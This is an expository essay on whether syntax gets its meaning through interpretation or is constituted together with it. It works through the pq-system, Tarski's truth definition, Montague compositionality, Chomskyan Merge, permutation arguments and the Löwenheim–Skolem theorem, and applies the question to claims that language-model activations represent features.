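# Whether meaning is assigned to syntax by interpretation or constituted together with it

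## What syntax, meaning and interpretation are

The syntax of a language consists of its symbols and the rules for combining them. Its semantics concerns what the resulting expressions mean, that is, which objects they stand for and under what conditions sentences are true. There are two broad accounts of how the two relate. On the interpretation view, one can specify the syntax completely without mentioning meaning, and a separate mapping then supplies the meaning. On the constitution view, contrasts between expressions, rules for using them or interactions between their users fix form and meaning together, so neither can be fully identified without the other. The disagreement began with languages and logical systems, but it also applies to artificial neural networks, since researchers now regularly report that a pattern of numbers inside a language model represents a bridge, a part of speech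 or the truth of a statement.

### A small formal language

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, with exact rules that determine which strings belong to it. A formal system adds axioms and rules of inference, which single out some of those strings as theorems. A very small example is the pq-system from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). *Perlen der Informatik I* (Křetínský, 2021) presents it to computer science students as follows.

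- The alphabet has three symbols: `p`, `q` and the hyphen.
- A string is well formed if it consists of some hyphens, a `p`, some more hyphens, a `q` and some more hyphens, with at least one hyphen in each group.
- For any string x of hyphens, `xp-qx-` is an axiom.
- If `xpyqz` is a theorem, and x, y and z are strings of hyphens, then `xpy-qz-` is a theorem too.

Replacing x with two hyphens gives the axiom `--p-q---`. Applying the rule once gives `--p--q----`, and applying it again gives `--p---q-----`. These steps only copy marks and add hyphens. Anyone who continues will notice a test for theorems that also involves only the marks: a well-formed string is a theorem exactly when the first two groups of hyphens together contain as many hyphens as the last.

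An interpretation is a function that assigns objects, sets or truth values to the expressions of a formal language. One interpretation of the pq-system reads each group of hyphens as the number of hyphens in it, `p` as "plus" and `q` as "equals". The string `--p---q-----` then means that 2 plus 3 equals 5, and every theorem is a correct sum. Křetínský also mentions subtraction. In that interpretation, the hyphens stand for the same numbers, but `p` means "equals" and `q` means "taken from". The symbols and rules are unchanged, but the same string now means that 2 equals 3 taken from 5, and every theorem is again true.

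Many other mappings would make the theorems false or nonsensical. Caviness (2011), in *pq-System Explorer*, an interactive version of the system, notes that Hofstadter offers one translation that makes no sense to people. An interpretation need only assign something to the symbols, but a useful one also makes the theorems true.

Changing the rules can change which interpretations are useful. Hofstadter later adds a second group of axioms, of the form `xp-qx`. Under the addition reading, the new axiom `--p-q--` means that 2 plus 1 equals 2. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University make all the theorems true again by reading `q` as "is greater than or equal to". Under that reading, however, some truths are not theorems, such as that 2 plus 9 is at least 1. Reading `q` as "equals or exceeds by 1" makes the theorems match the true statements exactly. But an interpretation cannot turn an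 ill-formed string into a theorem. Someone used to the addition reading may feel that `--p--p--q------` should be a theorem, since 2 plus 2 plus 2 is 6, but the formation rule excludes it because it contains two `p`s.

Logicians build their working languages in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) starts from names, variables, predicate letters, connectives, quantifiers and parentheses. Seven clauses state which strings of these are formulas, and an eighth excludes everything else. The entry proves from these clauses alone that every formula has as many left parentheses as right ones, because the simplest formulas have none and each clause that introduces parentheses adds a matching pair. An interpretation of such a language supplies a domain of objects, an object for each name and a set of objects for each one-place predicate. A recursive definition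 of truth then extends these assignments to whole sentences.

The entry first says that before that last step the language "has no meaning", then suggests it is "perhaps better" to say that its formulas get their meaning from the deductive system and the semantics. On the interpretation view, the meaning comes from the semantics. Some versions of the constitution view start from the deductive system, the rules for drawing inferences with the formulas.

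### Three claims about independence

"Syntax is independent of meaning" can express at least three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The *autonomy* claim is that one can study a syntax without using any meaning. The proof about parentheses and the discovery of the hyphen-counting test are examples of such study. The *underdetermination* claim is that a syntax does not determine a meaning. For example, the pq-system has the same strings, rules and theorems whether `p` means "plus" or "equals".

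Before anyone can apply a rule of inference, it must be settled which marks count as a `p`, which count as hyphens, and where one symbol stops and the next begins. The *identification* claim is that facts about meaning play no part in settling this. For example, the Loyola Marymount notes list a longer dash in the alphabet than the one they use in the theorems, and readers will take the two for a single symbol. A defender of the identification claim holds that the dash's meaning is not what makes this correct. A logician can accept autonomy without accepting the identification claim, because a proof about formulas takes the alphabet as given.

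The interpretation view accepts all three claims. The constitution view rejects the identification claim, and that rejection more or less defines it. It is compatible with autonomy as a description of method, since a logician can set meaning aside during a proof regardless of what was needed to establish the symbols.

Those who hold that syntax and meaning are constituted together disagree about whether syntax underdetermines meaning. All of them can agree that the shape of marks alone does not settle their meaning. But those who think that rules of use fix meaning will deny that two expressions could share all their rules of use and still differ in meaning. They can say that the addition and subtraction readings belong to two wider practices that share the pq rules but differ in others. Kuczynski (2006) takes another position in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory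 of Mind*, identifying the syntax of a sentence with the more generic facts about its semantics. The syntax of "Fred is an elephant" includes the fact that "Fred" names an individual, but not which individual it names. On this account, one must know a good deal about an expression's meaning to tell what syntactic form it has, yet its syntax leaves much of its meaning undetermined.

### Four uses of the word "syntax"

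Logicians use "syntax" for the rules that define a formal language and its derivations, while linguists use it for the grammar of a natural language such as English. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, gives examples of the linguist's sense: "Ron" is a noun, "loves" is a two-place predicate, and "Maggie is loved by Ron" is the passive of "Ron loves Maggie". According to Devitt, in both senses an expression has its syntactic properties solely because of its relations to other expressions in the same system.

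Some writers also use "syntax", or "form", for physical shape. The inscription "Fa" would begin with a mark of the same shape even if it belonged to no language. Devitt strictly distinguishes physical form from syntax because the two can vary independently. A spoken sentence and its written version have the same syntax but almost no physical properties in common. Two printouts of "Dad is cooking" can look the same but may differ in syntax.

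In computer science, "syntax" can also mean the states that a machine manipulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes Alan Turing's abstract computer as handling symbols much as a person doing arithmetic handles pencil marks. In an actual computer, each symbol is a physical pattern of on-off switches. However, Block and Rey's *Mind, computational theories of* (1998) defines computation over symbols specified by rules of combination, and allows that these symbols also have meanings. For example, the rules of addition apply to decimal numerals, which name numbers. A computer's "syntax" can therefore be its switch settings or the numerals they realise. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to popularise the idea that thinking is computation, used "formal", "syntactic" and "nonsemantic" as rough synonyms. Devitt considers this usage confusing,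 and it does obscure the identification claim, because calling syntax "nonsemantic" makes that claim part of the definition.

### What happens inside a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. (Philosophers use "token" to mean a single utterance or inscription.) A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number on the list. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

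These vectors come from training. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) illustrates this with word2vec, an early program in which each word switches on one input unit that feeds a much narrower central layer. The activity of that layer is a compact vector for the word. In current models, training adjusts the token vectors together with the rest of the network to improve the predictions.

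From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions in the text. The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can differ depending on whether "river" or "loan" occurs nearby. The MLP step transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vectors. A layer's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for an input. The model turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token.

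Researchers look for features in these activations. A feature is a pattern, often a direction in the space of possible activations, that they take to stand for one property. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each with its own strength. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis on two levels. There is a list of concepts C₁ to Cₙ, a function *emb* that takes each concept to a vector, and an activation that is the sum of those vectors:

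$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{emb}(C_i)$$

This is close to an interpretation in the logician's sense, except that it maps what the patterns stand for to the patterns, rather than the reverse. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which a team found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into many candidate features. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that amplifying this feature led the network to fixate on the bridge.

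*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the internal pattern and sometimes for the property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Following standard usage in philosophy, the paper calls the pattern the *vehicle* and what it represents its *content*.

### What it takes for an activation to "represent" something

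To find out whether a model represents which words are nouns, a researcher usually starts by collecting sentences, labeling the nouns, recording the activations at some layer and training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about nouns. Barez and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, so a careful researcher also strengthens or removes the pattern and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. The researcher then writes that "this direction represents nouns".

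How much the sentence asserts varies a good deal. In much of machine learning any intermediate state of a network counts as a representation, which makes the assertion trivial. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes something more demanding. An internal state R of a system represents z if four conditions hold:

- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit that information.
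- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, that is, behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

"Information" here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) measures how unpredictable R is and H(R|z) measures how unpredictable it remains once z is known. The condition requires only that I(R, z) be greater than zero. Yetman proposes that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

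The philosopher Harding had earlier also required that the state be capable of misrepresenting. Yetman drops this requirement, arguing that a map can lead to failure as reliably as to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost in a consistent way, but still has a map of Toronto.

The two views differ over what would make a sentence such as "this direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge" true. On the interpretation view, its truth depends on two separable things, the direction itself and a correct mapping that assigns the bridge to it. Anyone can write down the direction as a list of numbers without mentioning bridges. Williams and colleagues list several things that could make a mapping correct, including the vector's relations to inputs, to outputs, to training examples or to other vehicles. Yetman's conditions could also serve. Whichever answer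 is right, the direction would have been the same vehicle if the mapping had assigned it something else.

On the constitution view, the numbers alone are not yet a vehicle. The contrasts and uses that give a feature its content also determine which activations count as occurrences of that feature and which differences between them matter. The sentence is true only if the pattern has the right place among those contrasts and uses. So a researcher who is wrong about the bridge may also be wrong that there was a single feature to find.

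The interpretation and constitution views differ on how to describe an experiment in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which inserted an activation pattern from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. Phi-3's output shifted measurably towards the neighbourhood of the original input, compared with a control, but its freely generated text diverged from the original content. The paper concludes that the vehicle transferred and that nothing follows about the content. Someone who holds the interpretation view can accept that wording. On the constitution view, a pattern of numbers has certainly arrived in Phi-3, but whether it is the same vehicle there depends partly on what it means there.

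## How an interpretation gives a formal language its meaning

The pq-system has only one pattern of sentence, so a short list of readings is enough to interpret it. A language with "and", "not", "every" and "some" has infinitely many patterns, so an interpretation can list meanings only for the basic symbols. Those meanings must determine whether each sentence is true. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski defined how they do this, and his definition is the standard form of the interpretation view.

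### Truth in a structure

The obvious plan is to define the truth of a complex sentence from the truth of its parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, this fails for "for all x, G". On its own, G contains a variable that stands for nothing in particular, so it is neither true nor false. Tarski therefore started from a more general relation, satisfaction. An *assignment* gives each variable an object from the domain. The structure supplies the domain and, for each two-place predicate R, a set of ordered pairs. The main clauses (reading each "if" as "if and only if") are:

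- An assignment satisfies R(x, y) if the objects it gives to x and y form, in that order, one of R's pairs.
- It satisfies "F and G" if it satisfies F and it satisfies G.
- It satisfies "not F" if it does not satisfy F.
- It satisfies ∀x G ("for every x, G") if G holds for every assignment that differs from it at most in the object for x.
- It satisfies ∃x G ("for some x, G") if G holds for at least one such assignment.

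A sentence, which has no free variables, is true in the structure if every assignment satisfies it.

Suppose an interpretation has a domain of three objects, rock, paper and scissors, and assigns to the predicate B the pairs (rock, scissors), (scissors, paper) and (paper, rock). Then B means "beats", and ∀x∃y B(x, y) means that everything beats something. There are nine ways to assign these objects to the variables x and y.

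1. Three of the nine satisfy B(x, y), one for each listed pair.
2. An assignment satisfies ∃y B(x, y) if some choice of object for y produces a listed pair. If x is rock, scissors will do. If x is paper, rock will do, and if x is scissors, paper will. So all nine assignments satisfy this formula.
3. An assignment satisfies ∀x∃y B(x, y) if the previous formula holds whatever object x receives. It does, so all nine satisfy the sentence, and it is true.

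Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y∀x B(x, y), which means that there is something everything beats, including itself. The sentence is false because no object loses to all three of rock, paper and scissors.

Now let the domain be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let B contain the pairs whose first number is smaller than the second. Only six assignments satisfy ∃y B(x, y), because nothing in the domain is larger than 3, so ∀x∃y B(x, y) is false. The string and its formation rules are the same as before. On the interpretation view, the whole difference in meaning comes from the structure.

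Tarski first defined truth in 1933, and with one exception he applied the definition to languages whose sentences already had meanings that made them true or false. He defined truth in a second language, the metalanguage, which contained a translation of every sentence in the first. The definition had to imply, for each sentence, an equivalence such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Such a definition identifies the true sentences of a language one can already translate, but it does not give meaning to marks that had none. The definition that logicians now use comes from a 1956 paper by Tarski and Robert Vaught. It leaves predicates and names without any fixed meaning until someone applies the language to a structure. The interpretation view relies on this later definition.

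Even the 1956 version depends on a language that already has meaning, because describing the structure above requires the words "rock" and "beats" or a mathematical language that the reader understands. Tarski also showed that a language rich enough to define its own truth would generate the liar paradox, so he concluded that truth for a language must always be defined in a stronger language. A defender of the interpretation view can accept this, because the definition is meant to explain how the meanings of infinitely many sentences depend on the meanings of a few symbols, not how those symbols first came to stand for anything.

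### Soundness and completeness

Rules of inference mention only the shapes of formulas. Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ when the rules allow a derivation of φ from the premises Γ, and Γ ⊨ φ when φ is true in every structure in which all the premises are true. Two theorems connect them:

- *Soundness*: if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ. The rules never lead from truths to a falsehood.
- *Completeness*: if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ. The rules can reach everything that follows from the premises.

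Both hold for standard first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over objects. Kurt Gödel published the completeness proof in 1930.

In the rock, paper and scissors structure, "everything beats something" is true and "there is something everything beats" is false, so by soundness no derivation leads from the first sentence to the second. Checking nine assignments is therefore enough to rule out infinitely many possible derivations. Conversely, by completeness, if no structure of any size makes the premises true and the conclusion false, then a finite derivation exists, even if nobody has found it.

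These theorems are probably the best evidence for the interpretation view. Derivability is defined in terms of marks alone and logical consequence in terms of objects and truth, yet both definitions pick out the same relation between premises and conclusions. Completeness would be trivial if "true" meant "derivable". Tarski made a similar point when he wrote that the results known by 1930 "only receive a clear content" once there is a precise definition of a true sentence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski*).

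However, the match concerns only what holds in all structures, and a single structure can have truths that cannot be derived. Gödel proved in 1931 that no list of true axioms that a machine could write out is enough to derive every truth about adding and multiplying whole numbers. This also favours treating truth and proof as separate. But the theorems do not determine which structure a language is about, which is less helpful to the interpretation view. Replacing a structure's objects one for one with others leaves the same sentences true, and the usual completeness proof builds its structure out of the language's own expressions.

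### Montague's condition

Tarski's definition applied to languages that logicians had designed. Around 1970 the American logician Richard Montague argued that English did not differ from these languages in any way that mattered to theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* describes this as a second revolution, which brought mathematical methods into semantics after Noam Chomsky had brought them into syntax.

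Montague required the interpretation h to be a homomorphism, a map that preserves the way things are put together. For every syntactic operation F there must be a semantic operation G such that

$$h(F(a,b)) = G(h(a),h(b))$$

In words, combining two expressions and then interpreting the result must give the same meaning as interpreting each expression and then combining the meanings. This is the usual mathematical form of *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

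Take "Every boy likes Ann" in a domain of three people, Tom, Sam and Ann. Tom and Sam are the boys, both like Ann, and Ann likes Tom.

| Expression | How it arises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| likes | word | the function from each person to the set of people who like that person |
| Ann | word | Ann |
| likes Ann | F₁(likes, Ann) | {Tom, Sam} |
| every | word | the function from a set A to the collection of all sets that include A |
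| boy | word | {Tom, Sam} |
| every boy | F₂(every, boy) | the collection containing {Tom, Sam} and {Tom, Sam, Ann} |
| every boy likes Ann | F₃(every boy, likes Ann) | true |

The semantic operations G₁ and G₂ apply a function to an argument. G₃ checks whether the meaning of the verb phrase is in the collection that the subject denotes. The set {Tom, Sam} is in that collection, so the sentence is true.

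The usual logical translation of "Every boy likes Ann" is "for every x, if x is a boy, then x likes Ann", and no part of it corresponds to "every boy". *Compositionality in Context* (Baltag, van Benthem and Westerståhl 2020) recounts that earlier analyses, such as Bertrand Russell's, in effect treated English grammar as misleading. Montague kept the grammar and chose more complex meanings, such as a collection of sets for "every boy".

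Tarski's definition needs a similar adjustment. If an assignment gives rock to both x and y, then B(x, y) and B(x, x) are both false under it, since rock does not beat itself. But ∃y B(x, y) is true under that assignment, while ∃y B(x, x) is false. A formula's truth value under one assignment therefore does not determine its truth value under that assignment once a quantifier is added. Janssen explains in *Compositionality* that the solution is to take the set of all assignments that satisfy a formula as its meaning. Adding ∃y to the front of a formula then corresponds to a single operation on sets, which adds every assignment that differs from a member only in the object for y. In the example, that operation turned three assignments into nine.

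The interpretation applies to derivations, and one string can have several. Kracht (2010), in *Lectures on Interpreted Languages and Compositionality*, gives the example of a number that is square-free or is a product of two primes and greater than 100. The number 71 is square-free, meaning no square above 1 divides it, so it fits this description if "greater than 100" applies only to the product of two primes, but not if it applies to both alternatives.

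Not everyone accepts that English works like a formal language. In *Hand or Hammer?*, Stokhof compares a formal language to a hammer, which people choose to pick up for a task, and everyday language to a hand. Logicians who wanted to reform natural language had to assume that they could grasp thoughts without it and then judge its sentences inadequate, which Stokhof considers a strong assumption. Stokhof offers the comparison only as a description of how people experience language, and it does not refute Montague. But it shows where the analogy with logic is weakest. A logician can write down a structure and then attach symbols to it, whereas English speakers never had a stock of meanings before they had words for them.

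### Syntax first

According to Chomsky's thesis of the autonomy of syntax, the rules that build the sentences of a human language do not refer to meaning. This is stronger than the autonomy claim about formal languages, which is only that one *can* study their syntax without using meaning. His best-known example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It makes no sense, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical, and they reject the same words in reverse order.

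Kracht basically agrees that people can tell ungrammatical sentences from merely odd ones, though they often need some education to do so. But it is puzzling how a child could learn the distinction, because a child who hears only correct speech hears only sentences that are both grammatical and meaningful, with no examples that separate the two properties.

*Syntax-Semantics Interface* (Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky, 2023) gives a recent algebraic version of the thesis. It starts from a single operation, Merge, which joins two items into an unordered pair. Merging "likes" with "Ann" gives {likes, Ann}, and merging the result with "Tom" gives {Tom, {likes, Ann}}. Repeating this produces trees with two branches at each fork and words at the tips. A separate process, externalization, determines word order. The first requirement on the theory is that syntax is autonomous, and the second is that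 interpretation starts from syntactic structure, which is not itself semantic.

To take a tree T apart, they use an operation called a coproduct:

$$\Delta(T) = T \otimes 1 + 1 \otimes T + \sum_{v} F_v \otimes T/F_v$$

Each term in the sum pairs a group of subtrees, F_v, with what is left of T without them. Merge can then move a phrase to the top of a tree, as with "which book" in "Which book did Tom read?". Marcolli and colleagues also use this algebra for interpretation. They adapt the mathematics of renormalization, a procedure physicists use to extract finite values from integrals that come out infinite. The adapted version assigns meanings consistently across a tree and its subtrees, and rejects trees for which this is impossible.

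In Montague's theory, meanings have operations of their own, whereas for Marcolli and colleagues, computation happens only in syntax. They treat semantics as essentially a space in which some meanings are closer together than others, and its compositional structure comes from the syntax. Marcolli and Skigin (2025) treat syntax as autonomous in *Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain*, where they study how structures form and change under repeated Merge and leave meaning to the separate interface.

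Meaning influences this syntax in at least one place. When a phrase moves, it can either be deleted from its old position or leave a marker there, called a trace. Marcolli and colleagues had earlier preferred deletion, which avoids labeling the inside of the tree. For interpretation they keep the trace, because a listener has to connect "which book" with the thing Tom read. Both versions can be defined without mentioning meaning, so the syntax remains autonomous, but the reason for choosing the trace was semantic.

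The distribution of theta roles, such as the one who acts and the one acted on, is a harder case. In *Theta Theory*, Marcolli and Larson (2025) let Merge build trees freely and then filter out those in which the roles do not match what the words require. Kracht, however, complains that linguists have more often than not used theta roles to encode semantic properties in syntax. If so, the filter is a semantic test. Merge would still build trees without using meaning, but which trees survive would depend on meaning.

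### Syntax in machines

Soundness explains why a machine can reason without understanding anything. If its rules are sound and its premises true, its conclusions will be true, even though it responds only to the shapes of symbols. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1985 that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. Fodor had already applied the idea to minds in 1980. His *formality condition* says that mental processes operate on representations only through their formal properties, and have no access to what the representations refer to or whether they are true. One thought causes another because of its form, but the thoughts also have contents, and in a well-designed mind the causal steps correspond to sensible inferences.

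Haugeland's remark is easy to overstate, because someone, or perhaps evolution, has to arrange the rules so that they preserve truth under the intended interpretation. A machine running the pq-system with Hofstadter's second group of axioms would follow its rules perfectly and still produce false sums when its strings are read as addition. Gödel's result means that no consistent set of mechanical rules can derive all the truths of arithmetic. The remark also presupposes that the machine has a syntax, and John Searle later denied that having a syntax is a fact about a machine's physics.

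Interpretation has succeeded most clearly with programming languages. Janssen discusses the expression `x+1`, whose value depends on what the computer has stored for `x`. If the stored value is 7, the expression denotes 8. To give it one stable meaning, computer scientists treat it as a function from memory states to numbers. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, is correct if the translation preserves these meanings.

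Neural networks fit the picture less easily. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, distinguishes two ways in which a language-processing model can be compositional. In the first, e parses the text and g assigns something to every part of the parse, and a researcher can inspect both steps. Because g also applies to fragments, a researcher can study the meaning of a phrase such as "to the park" on its own. In the second, the model only behaves as if such a g existed. Duneau built models of the first kind from quantum circuits and from small neural networks, and trained them on simple stories about people who move around and pick things up. The quantum and neural versions scored within 5% of each other on two tests of compositional behaviour but at least 10% apart on a third, and the neural versions were more prone to overfitting.

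An ordinary language model comes without a mapping g. Someone who says that a direction in its activations represents the Golden Gate Bridge is proposing one entry in such a mapping, for a part of the model that no grammar identified in advance.

### Is compositionality empty?

Montague's condition looks like a substantial claim about language. Several theorems suggest that it rules out nothing.

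Janssen starts with a grammar that fails the condition. It forms numerals by writing a digit in front of an existing numeral. "7" and "007" mean the same number, so writing a 2 in front of each should give two numerals with the same meaning, but it gives "27" and "2007". No operation G can produce both results from the same inputs. If the grammar instead writes the new digit d at the end of a numeral for n, the meaning is always 10 × n + d, and the condition holds. This change to the grammar is made for a semantic reason, and it leaves the numerals and their meanings the same.

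Janssen then proves that if an algorithm can list a language's sentences, every computable assignment of meanings to them is compositional under some grammar. The proof uses rules that build each sentence with an extra mark at the end, followed by a last rule that removes the mark. Copies of the marked strings serve as provisional meanings. The semantic counterpart of the last rule computes the sentence's assigned meaning from the finished string. Each syntactic step has a matching semantic step, as Montague required, but only the last one gives the sentence its actual meaning.

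*On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (Westerståhl 1998) sets out an argument by Johan van Benthem that does not change the grammar. If every expression has exactly one derivation, one can choose any meanings for the words and any semantic operations to match the syntactic ones, and exactly one homomorphism extends these choices to all complex expressions. Van Benthem concluded that compositionality by itself does not significantly constrain a theory of meaning. Zadrozny's *From compositional to systematic semantics* proves a third result of this kind by changing the meanings, but also shows that some assignments fail if the meaning function must belong to a restricted class.

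Westerståhl replies that van Benthem's argument fixes only the meanings of words, while real disputes also involve judgments about whole sentences. "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in the same circumstances. But adding "He whistles" to each gives results that differ in meaning, because "he" can refer back to the man only in the first. If meanings are truth conditions, no choice of semantic operations will make the semantics compositional, so one has to revise the account of meaning, as later theories did. Janssen's theorem ignores whatever grammatical structure the language already had.

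Westerståhl also gives a much simpler way to make any assignment m compositional, which is to replace it with

$$m'(a) = \langle a, m(a) \rangle$$

The new meaning of an expression is a pair of the expression itself and its old meaning. No two expressions now have the same meaning, so there are no synonyms whose exchange could cause trouble. This works by putting the form into the meaning, which a defender of the interpretation view should not want to do.

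Janssen does not regard the condition as empty either. The proofs start from a complete assignment of meanings, and finding one is the hard part of semantics. Janssen treats compositionality as a method for designing a theory, not as a claim about languages that observation could refute.

### Signs as pairs of form and meaning

Kracht agrees that the principle has no empirical impact as long as theorists can adjust the data. The proposed cure is to define a language from the start as a set of signs, each a pair ⟨e, m⟩ of an expression and a meaning, and to restrict what may count as either. Grammatical rules then combine signs, and Kracht's hypothesis of *Independence* says that each rule f splits into two:

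$$f(\langle\alpha,x\rangle,\langle\beta,y\rangle) = \langle f^{\gamma}(\alpha,\beta),\, f^{\mu}(x,y)\rangle$$

The new form depends only on the old forms α and β (the autonomy of syntax), and the new meaning only on the old meanings x and y (compositionality).

Some languages now fail, such as Kracht's example with four signs: ⟨a, 0⟩, ⟨b, 1⟩, ⟨ab, 2⟩ and ⟨ab, 3⟩. If "ab" is a combination of "a" and "b", and they can be combined in only one way, the same operation would have to turn 0 and 1 into both 2 and 3. One could avoid this by listing "ab" as an idiom. Any finite language can be described by a list, so the principle constrains only infinite languages, and one can never be certain of having described the whole of an infinite language correctly.

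The principle that meanings may not contain any trace of form also affects logic. It implies that the variables x and y mean the same, because they differ only in name, and so B(x, y) and B(y, x) mean the same too. Tarski's sets of assignments distinguish the two formulas only because assignments refer to variables by name, which puts a little form into the meaning. Kracht shows that, without this device, parts of predicate logic with finitely many variables are compositional, but the version with infinitely many has no compositional context-free grammar (one whose rules apply to a phrase whatever surrounds it). Kracht has therefore answered the emptiness objection, but only by excluding the standard semantics that the interpretation view began with.

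The reply also includes the concession that meaning helps to determine what the symbols of a natural language are, which contradicts the identification claim. If we consider only letters, "eel" is part of "reel" and "ice" is part of "rice". Once meanings are included, Kracht says, the basic units are morphemes, the smallest meaningful pieces of words. A defender of the identification claim can answer that meaning is only *evidence* for units that exist independently of it. That is plausible for a formal language, whose designer has stipulated the alphabet. It is less clear what the independent facts would be for the morphemes of English or the features of a language model, which nobody stipulated.

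Compositionality also doesn't require words to have their meanings first. Baltag and colleagues describe a theorem by Wilfrid Hodges that starts from the meanings of whole sentences. Two expressions count as synonymous if exchanging them never changes whether a sentence is meaningful or what it means. If every expression occurs in some sentence, this always yields a compositional assignment of meanings. A word's meaning is then what it contributes to the sentences that contain it. This fits the constitution view rather well, although the theorem takes the sentences, their grammar and their meanings as given.

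Kracht nevertheless keeps a central part of the interpretation view. Expressions and meanings belong to two separate sets, and a sign is any pairing of an expression with a meaning. The word "crane" is a single expression in two signs, paired with a bird in one and a machine in the other. That description makes sense only if one can recognise the expression as the same without knowing which meaning it has. A defender of the constitution view could reply that English has two words here, which sound alike but differ in the contrasts and uses that make each the word it is. Treating signs as pairs does not decide between these descriptions.

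## Why the true sentences do not single out one interpretation

Tarski's definition settles which sentences are true once a language has an interpretation, but not which interpretation it has. For a language already in use, an obvious proposal is that the right interpretation is the one that makes the right sentences true. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) describes a family of theories that develop this idea in two steps. They pair whole sentences with the circumstances in which people use them, then hold that a word means whatever the best theory of those pairings assigns to it. The pq-system, a tiny language, has at least two interpretations that make all its theorems true. A larger language also has more than one such interpretation, however many true sentences it contains.

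### Permuting three people

In the earlier example, Tom and Sam are boys who both like Ann, and Ann likes Tom. A permutation of these three people is a rule that sends each of them to one of the three, with no two sent to the same person. Let π be the permutation that sends Tom to Sam, Sam to Ann and Ann to Tom. Applying π to everything the words refer to gives a new interpretation.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
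|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Sam |
| "Sam" | Sam | Ann |
| "Ann" | Ann | Tom |
| "boy" | Tom, Sam | Sam, Ann |
| "likes" | (Tom, Ann), (Sam, Ann), (Ann, Tom) | (Sam, Tom), (Ann, Tom), (Tom, Sam) |

"Tom is a boy" is now about Sam and is true because "boy" now applies to him. "Ann is a boy" is now about Tom and is still false because "boy" no longer applies to him. "Every boy likes Ann" now requires the pairs (Sam, Tom) and (Ann, Tom) to be in the new relation for "likes", and both are.

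No sentence of the language changes its truth value, however long it is. In general, the new interpretation replaces the object c that a name refers to with π(c), and replaces each relation R with

$$R' = \{(\pi(a), \pi(b)) : (a,b) \in R\}$$

If an assignment satisfies a formula under the old interpretation, applying π to every object it assigns gives an assignment that satisfies the formula under the new one. Every assignment has exactly one such counterpart, so the clauses for "and", "not", "every" and "some" give the same results under both interpretations. The two structures are *isomorphic*, meaning that a one-to-one matching between them preserves all their relations.

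Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call this the push-through construction, and π can send objects outside the original domain. If π sends the three people to three teaspoons, "Every boy likes Ann" becomes a truth about teaspoons. Montague's condition does not exclude this interpretation either, since the teaspoon meanings combine in the same way as the originals.

Hilary Putnam made the argument famous. His *Models and Reality* (1980) considers an interpretation on which "cat" applies to dogs and "dog" to cats, with all the other predicates adjusted to compensate. Putnam, who did not believe that "cat" might really refer to dogs, meant the absurd result to discredit the assumptions that lead to it, as Button stresses in *The Limits of Realism* (2013).

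One might object that a sentence's meaning also determines whether it would have been true in other circumstances. Putnam answered by permuting the objects in every possible situation, not just the actual one. Button considers this slightly hasty, because "Tom" presumably refers to the same person in every situation in which Tom exists. The permutations for different situations therefore have to agree, even though different situations contain different people.

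### The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem

A permutation leaves the number of objects unchanged, but when the domain is infinite, the true sentences do not determine even that number. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a first-order theory that is true in some infinite structure is true in structures of every infinite size, provided its sentences could be written in a single, possibly endless, list.

An infinite set is *countable* if one can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers, so infinite sets can differ in size. His result is a theorem of standard set theory, yet if set theory is true in any structure, it is also true in a countable one, where "the set of real numbers" has only countably many members. The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this is not a contradiction. Cantor's theorem is that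 no relation pairs the real numbers one for one with the whole numbers. In the countable structure, "no relation" covers only the relations that the structure contains, and the relation that pairs its real numbers with the whole numbers exists outside it.

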